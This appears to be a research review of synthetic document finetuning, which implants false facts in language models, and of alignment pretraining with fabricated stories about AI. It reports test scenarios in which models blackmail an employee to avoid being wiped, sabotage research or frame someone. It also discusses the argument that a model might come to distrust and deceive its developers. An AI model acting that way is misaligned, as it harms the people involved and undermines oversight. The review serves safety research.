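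The model answered questions better about people introduced under tag A. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with different tags and aliases, and they describe the difference as small but significant. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. It also depended on how often the definitions under each tag were correct in the first stage. When half the definitions under each tag were correct, the tags had no effect. When 95% were correct under tag A and only 5% under tag B, the tag influenced the model more than whether a definition agreed with the answers.

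One possible mechanism involves gradients. The gradient of a model's error on a text shows how the error changes as the parameters change, and each training step moves the parameters a small distance *η* against it. If *g<sub>d</sub>* is the gradient for a definition and *g<sub>q</sub>* the gradient for a question about the same person, then a step on the definition changes the error on the question by about

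$$\Delta L_q\approx-\eta\,g_d\cdot g_q$$

The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more the model's answers improve when it trains on the definition alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found closer alignment for definitions with tag A, including definitions the model had not yet trained on. They don't know what causes the alignment.

The tag seems to have affected how the model learned the definition. The model probably doesn't recall the source later and decide whether to trust it, because a linear probe on its activations while it was answering a question could not identify which tag the definition had carried. A model might therefore discount a kind of text without ever judging it unreliable.

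The effect first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and grew with size, which is a reason to take it seriously for much larger models. But the data are far simpler than real documents, and it remains unexplained why the model, when asked for names directly, did even better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with tag A.

Machine style could act like tag B only if machine-written text had been a poor guide to the rest of a model's training data. Some machine-written text is a poor guide, but a machine-written summary of an accurate article is usually a good guide to other articles on the subject. The documents in an SDF corpus also all support the same claim, so each one helps the model predict the others.

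### Realism compared with consistency

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of a document matter by starting with poor drafts that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the false fact only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders. Claude then revised the drafts with a different aim each time. Making them more consistent with the context or more direct in stating the false fact substantially strengthened the trained model's belief in it. Making them more realistic mattered much less.

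Suppose a corpus is meant to teach a model that blocked drains cracked the supports of Harrow Lane bridge. This result implies that correcting a report that blames heavy lorries, or naming the drains in a report that mentions only "maintenance issues", would help much more than adding a missing dateline. In the team's experiment with names, replacing invented institutions with real ones had no effect.

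The document format still seems useful. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on plain expository text that explained the false fact but wasn't framed as an article, memo or any other document. With the same number of tokens, the synthetic documents produced stronger belief in the false fact. The documents' greater variety may explain this, so the result doesn't show that the models took them for real ones.

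The plausibility of the claim matters more than that of the document. Before training, the team measured the probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most of the tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in belief across 24 false facts after training. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

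### Documents that admit they are false

Slocum and colleagues group their false facts by plausibility. Egregious ones contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Subtle ones sound reasonable until someone examines them, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most plausible ones concern recent events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022.

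The team then added warnings to the training data. The shortest said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the universe context and identified the false parts. Another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". In separate runs, the team told the model to pretend that the false facts were true, or taught it about the SDF method.

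| Change | Belief in egregious facts | Belief in more plausible facts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at the top of each document | Weaker | Little or no change |
| Warning in synthetic conversations | Weaker | No change |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | None | Much weaker on one test, but not gone |
| Instruction to pretend, in conversations | None | None |
| Information about SDF | No change | No change |

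When Slocum and colleagues asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it noticed the warnings and recognised that the documents were false. They offer two explanations for why it learned the claims despite the warnings. Either the model doesn't use this ability during training, or it recognises the falsehood and learns the claim anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

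The training objective makes the result less surprising. If a document says that bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, the model has to predict "450" whether or not the page opens with a warning. Let *p* be the probability it gives to that token. Its error is −ln *p*, and the training step raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. With invented figures, the three kinds of training text might compare like this:

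| What comes before "450" | *p* before training | 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary article about baking | 1% | 0.99 |
| The same article under a warning | 20% | 0.80 |
| An instruction to pretend, with the false facts supplied | 95% | 0.05 |

A warning makes a false claim somewhat easier to predict, but the model still has a lot to learn from it. A model could in principle learn to predict "450" only on pages with a warning, but this seems to have happened only for egregious facts, and only partly. The fixed tag on the team's standard documents also had a limited effect, since the model still gave the false answer when asked.

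### Training a model to pretend

Belief failed to form when the model trained on conversations whose system prompt contained the whole false universe context, labelled it false and told the model to act as if it were true. The conversations followed this instruction. When the team tested the model without the prompt, it went back to giving true answers.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed only the part of the model that handles role-play, not the part it uses when speaking truthfully. The comparison of probabilities for "450" suggests a simpler possibility. An instruction-tuned model may already follow such a prompt well enough to predict the false answers, which leaves little for training to change. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning on documents also summarised the false claims but did not stop the model from believing the plausible ones.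 The model may make less use of a summary at the top of a document than of instructions in a system prompt.

A developer could compare the two explanations by measuring the model's error on each kind of training text before training. If the simpler explanation is right, the texts that fail to implant a belief should be the ones the model already predicts well. A text that starts with a high error and still implants no belief would favour the other explanation, that the model has a separate role-playing part.

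The experiment also helps to answer the objection that models trained with ordinary SDF are only pretending to believe the false claims. When the team told a model without this training to pretend that the false context was true, it gave false answers to ordinary questions, but was much less likely to keep to them when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models mostly kept to their false answers under scrutiny. In another test, a prompt told SDF models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this lowered their belief only slightly.

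Some of the egregious facts are exceptions. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a passage that stated it.

### Telling a model about SDF

A future model may have read about SDF and could in principle become suspicious of its own training data. Slocum and colleagues simulated this in two ways, using the blog post in which Wang and colleagues introduced SDF. They first removed the post's references to the facts under test. They then trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the post before applying SDF. For another set that had already been through SDF, they put the post in the system prompt during testing. Neither approach reduced the models' belief in the false facts.

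The first version is closer to what will happen, because descriptions of SDF are already on the web and will enter ordinary pretraining data. But learning that SDF exists doesn't necessarily lead a model to recognise a particular document as synthetic. The models may have learned from the post what SDF is without having any reason to connect it with an article about baking.

Slocum and colleagues also had the reasoning model Qwen3 32B examine its beliefs critically, with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and found almost no relationship between the amount of reasoning and belief in the false claims. The model rarely switched between the true and false claims within an answer, though in longer reasoning it occasionally compared them. In one example, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes but settled on 450°F. Current training may give models little practice in questioning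 what they take to be facts, and the team acknowledges that later training could change this.

### Looking reliable and having been reliable

The results with tags and those with warnings need not conflict, because they concern different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave each source a track record, so the model could learn from experience that tag B marked unreliable text. Slocum and colleagues changed how reliable a document looked or the statements it contained about itself. None of their experiments included a stage in which machine-written documents contradicted the rest of the training data.

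An experiment that combined the two designs could test whether machine style can become a sign of unreliability:

1. Collect reports by people about events that are new to the model, and have a language model write a second set about the same events.
2. Train one copy of a base model on both sets, with the machine-written reports agreeing with the human ones. Train another copy on versions that get the facts wrong.
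3. Train both copies on the same SDF corpus, without a tag or a warning.
4. Compare how strongly they believe the false fact.

If the copy trained on unreliable machine reports showed weaker belief, it would have learned to discount text in that style. Realism would then matter, since a document without the style would not be discounted. A second SDF corpus from a different generator would show whether the model had learned to discount machine writing in general or only writing with one model's habits.

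Developers may not need to set up the first stage deliberately. If the web fills with inaccurate machine-written pages, the ordinary training data of future base models will include them.

### Stories that don't claim to be true

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to change how a model behaves rather than a fact it believes. In their main test, a blackmail scenario, a model with access to an organisation's email discovers that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. The test measures how often the model threatens to expose the affair. In two related tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

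The team thinks that when a model's safety training doesn't cover such a situation, the model treats it as the start of a dramatic story and continues as the AI characters in its pretraining data would. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in the research sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Better stories might therefore change how the model predicts an AI character will act.

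In their first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about AI systems that act well, then on generic conversations. They trained a comparison model on the conversations alone. The stories reduced misbehaviour significantly across the tests, although the team had not aimed them at blackmail or similar temptations.

Larger collections did better. A mixture of more than 300 million tokens, mostly documents about Claude's constitution with some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65% to 19%. The added stories included about 12,000 that showed good "mental health", such as an AI character who sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding them to the earlier documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

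Most of the corpus behind the fall to 19% imitated blog posts, papers and podcasts, so that result isn't a clean test of openly fictional text. The experiment with stories alone is better evidence that a document can change a model's behaviour without passing as a factual report. But the comparison model had no extra documents, which leaves some doubt about the cause. Training a third model on stories about something else would show whether the good behaviour in the stories caused the change. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features the stories need.

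The stories were openly fictional, but they weren't labelled as written by a machine for training. Fiction may also work differently from false news. A reader can learn how a patient person handles an insult from a novel while knowing that the person never existed, but can't learn the date of a bridge closure from a news article they know is made up.

The most effective types of document about the constitution were those that imitated pretraining data and those that discussed the constitution openly, as in a student's essay. The team attributes this to the variety of formats and the room to explore the constitution's details. The team didn't compare realistic and unrealistic versions of the same document, so the result doesn't show that realism helped.

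When Kutasov and colleagues turned documents into a user's question and Claude's answer, models trained on the conversations knew less about the constitution and made up more than models trained on the documents. They think this is because models usually learn facts from documents, and learn from conversations mainly how an assistant behaves. A model trained on a conversation full of new claims might learn that the assistant invents things.

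How closely the examples resembled the tests also mattered less than the reasoning they contained. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined temptations much like those in the tests reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also reasoned about the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations about users' ethical dilemmas worked equally well.

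OpenAI's experiment with 340 million tokens shows that training on more synthetic documents isn't always enough to make a model behave as they describe. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better on OpenAI's version of the blackmail test than the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI. But the two scored about the same on most of the chat tests, and both scored at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On one benchmark, the documents about bad behaviour helped more. OpenAI suggests that making alignment more prominent may have helped. It is unknown whether the models recognised the documents as synthetic, and recognition wouldn't easily explain why both sets helped.

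### The argument that fabricated documents could backfire

A document could succeed in shaping a model and still cause trouble later, if the model came to resent how its developers had made it. Alexandre Variengien argued this in *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (June 2026), which concerns documents like those of Tice and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues. The argument runs as follows:

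1. Language models are good at working out where a text comes from. Nothing else in the training data refers to the fabricated documents, so a capable model should be able to recognise them.
2. Models can learn more from good sources than from bad ones, as the experiment with tags shows. They may therefore represent real and fabricated documents differently.
3. Later training gives the model a personality, which has to fit what the model can tell about its own history. Part of that history is that its developers invented a large amount of text because they didn't trust how it would otherwise behave.
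4. Fiction offers a character who fits, the hero of *The Matrix*, who discovers that his world is an illusion and rebels against those who created it. A model that identified with him might distrust its developers and deceive them.

The post is explicitly speculative, and some of its steps are better supported than others. There is good evidence that models can recognise machine writing in some conditions, and modest evidence from toy data that they can learn to discount a source. Nobody in the discussion cited an experiment in which synthetic documents made a model distrustful.

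One person who replied made this objection and added that the opposite effect seems more likely. A model with no particular disposition could resent later safety training, whereas a model that already had good values would have less reason to resent the documents that gave it those values. Variengien conceded that the evidence is weak but answered that a distrustful disposition, if it formed during pretraining, might be unusually hard to remove. The good disposition in the models of Tice and colleagues partly survived assistant training, so a bad one might too.

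In the same experiments, whether a bad disposition survived later training seemed to depend on how the documents were added. After identical assistant training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. But other ways of adding such documents produced a lasting increase in misaligned actions, so a developer can't count on later training to remove a bad disposition.

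The critics also pointed out that apparent credibility had made little difference in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Variengien replied that, in the same experiments, beliefs were brittle when a fact contradicted basic knowledge. A more capable model, with a more detailed picture of the world, might treat fabricated accounts of AI the way Llama 3.3 treated the inverse cube law. So far, size alone hasn't had this effect. When Slocum and colleagues tested models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief stayed level or grew stronger with size. But those models may all be well below the level of awareness that the argument concerns.

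Differences in scale also make these results harder to apply. Variengien contrasts 11 billion tokens of synthetic data in alignment pretraining with 20 million in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues and perhaps 2 million in the experiments with tags. The 11 billion tokens include documents about both good and bad behaviour, but each model trained on only one of these sets, or about 5.5 billion tokens. That is still 275 times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for one fact.

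| | Slocum and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tokens per model | 20 million | 5.5 billion |
| Share of training documents or tokens | Half of the documents used in fine-tuning | About 1% of the tokens used in pretraining |
| Tokens per fact or scenario | 20 million | About 2 million |

The larger corpus gives a model more chances to detect a pattern across documents, which supports the worry that it will recognise them as synthetic. But the larger corpus is a much smaller share of the model's training data, and its documents cover thousands of scenarios instead of repeating one claim. Experiments at the smaller scale therefore can't establish whether a large corpus would affect a model's trust in its developers.

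One critic argued that if a model realised only at the end of training that the documents were synthetic, the realisation would come too late to do harm. To be affected, the model would have to recognise the documents while it was still learning from them, which seems unlikely by default, or remember them in detail afterwards and reason about them. By then it would probably have trained on many other synthetic documents and have no obvious reason to single these out. The documents would also have served their purpose already if they had given the model a good starting point for later training.

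Variengien answered that a base model could store real and fabricated documents differently without being aware of anything, and that the personality that emerges later could draw on the difference. The experiments with tags make the first claim plausible, since the model learned differently from two sources without seeming to look up the source when it answered. They give less support to the second claim, because a model that can't tell which source a fact came from has little basis for resenting whoever supplied it. The argument gets more support from the models trained by Slocum and colleagues, in which probes could sometimes detect the synthetic origin of facts. No experiment has shown a model using such a trace to reason about its developers.

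It is also unclear why a model would expect its training data to be natural. A critic noted that availability, quality and budgets shape every corpus, and that developers use synthetic text for many ordinary purposes. Variengien distinguished synthetic text that teaches a skill, such as worked reasoning, from synthetic text that appears to describe the world. A model might reasonably object to the second kind but not the first. By that standard, an openly fictional story is less objectionable than an invented news report about a well-behaved AI, even if both teach the same behaviour.

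Including real texts about cooperation or good conduct more often in the training data, known as upsampling, would avoid fabrication. Both Variengien and the critic who suggested it suspected that there might not be enough such texts.

The two sides agreed on one measure, telling models what the documents are for. One critic doubted that this would make the documents less effective. The experiments with warnings give some support for that view, since models still learned plausible false facts despite a notice that the facts were false. An honest label explaining that a language model wrote a story to give later models examples of good conduct would be much milder, because it wouldn't contradict anything in the story. Nobody in the discussion cited a test of such a label on alignment documents. A test would need to measure both the model's conduct and what it later says about its developers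 when it learns how they trained it.
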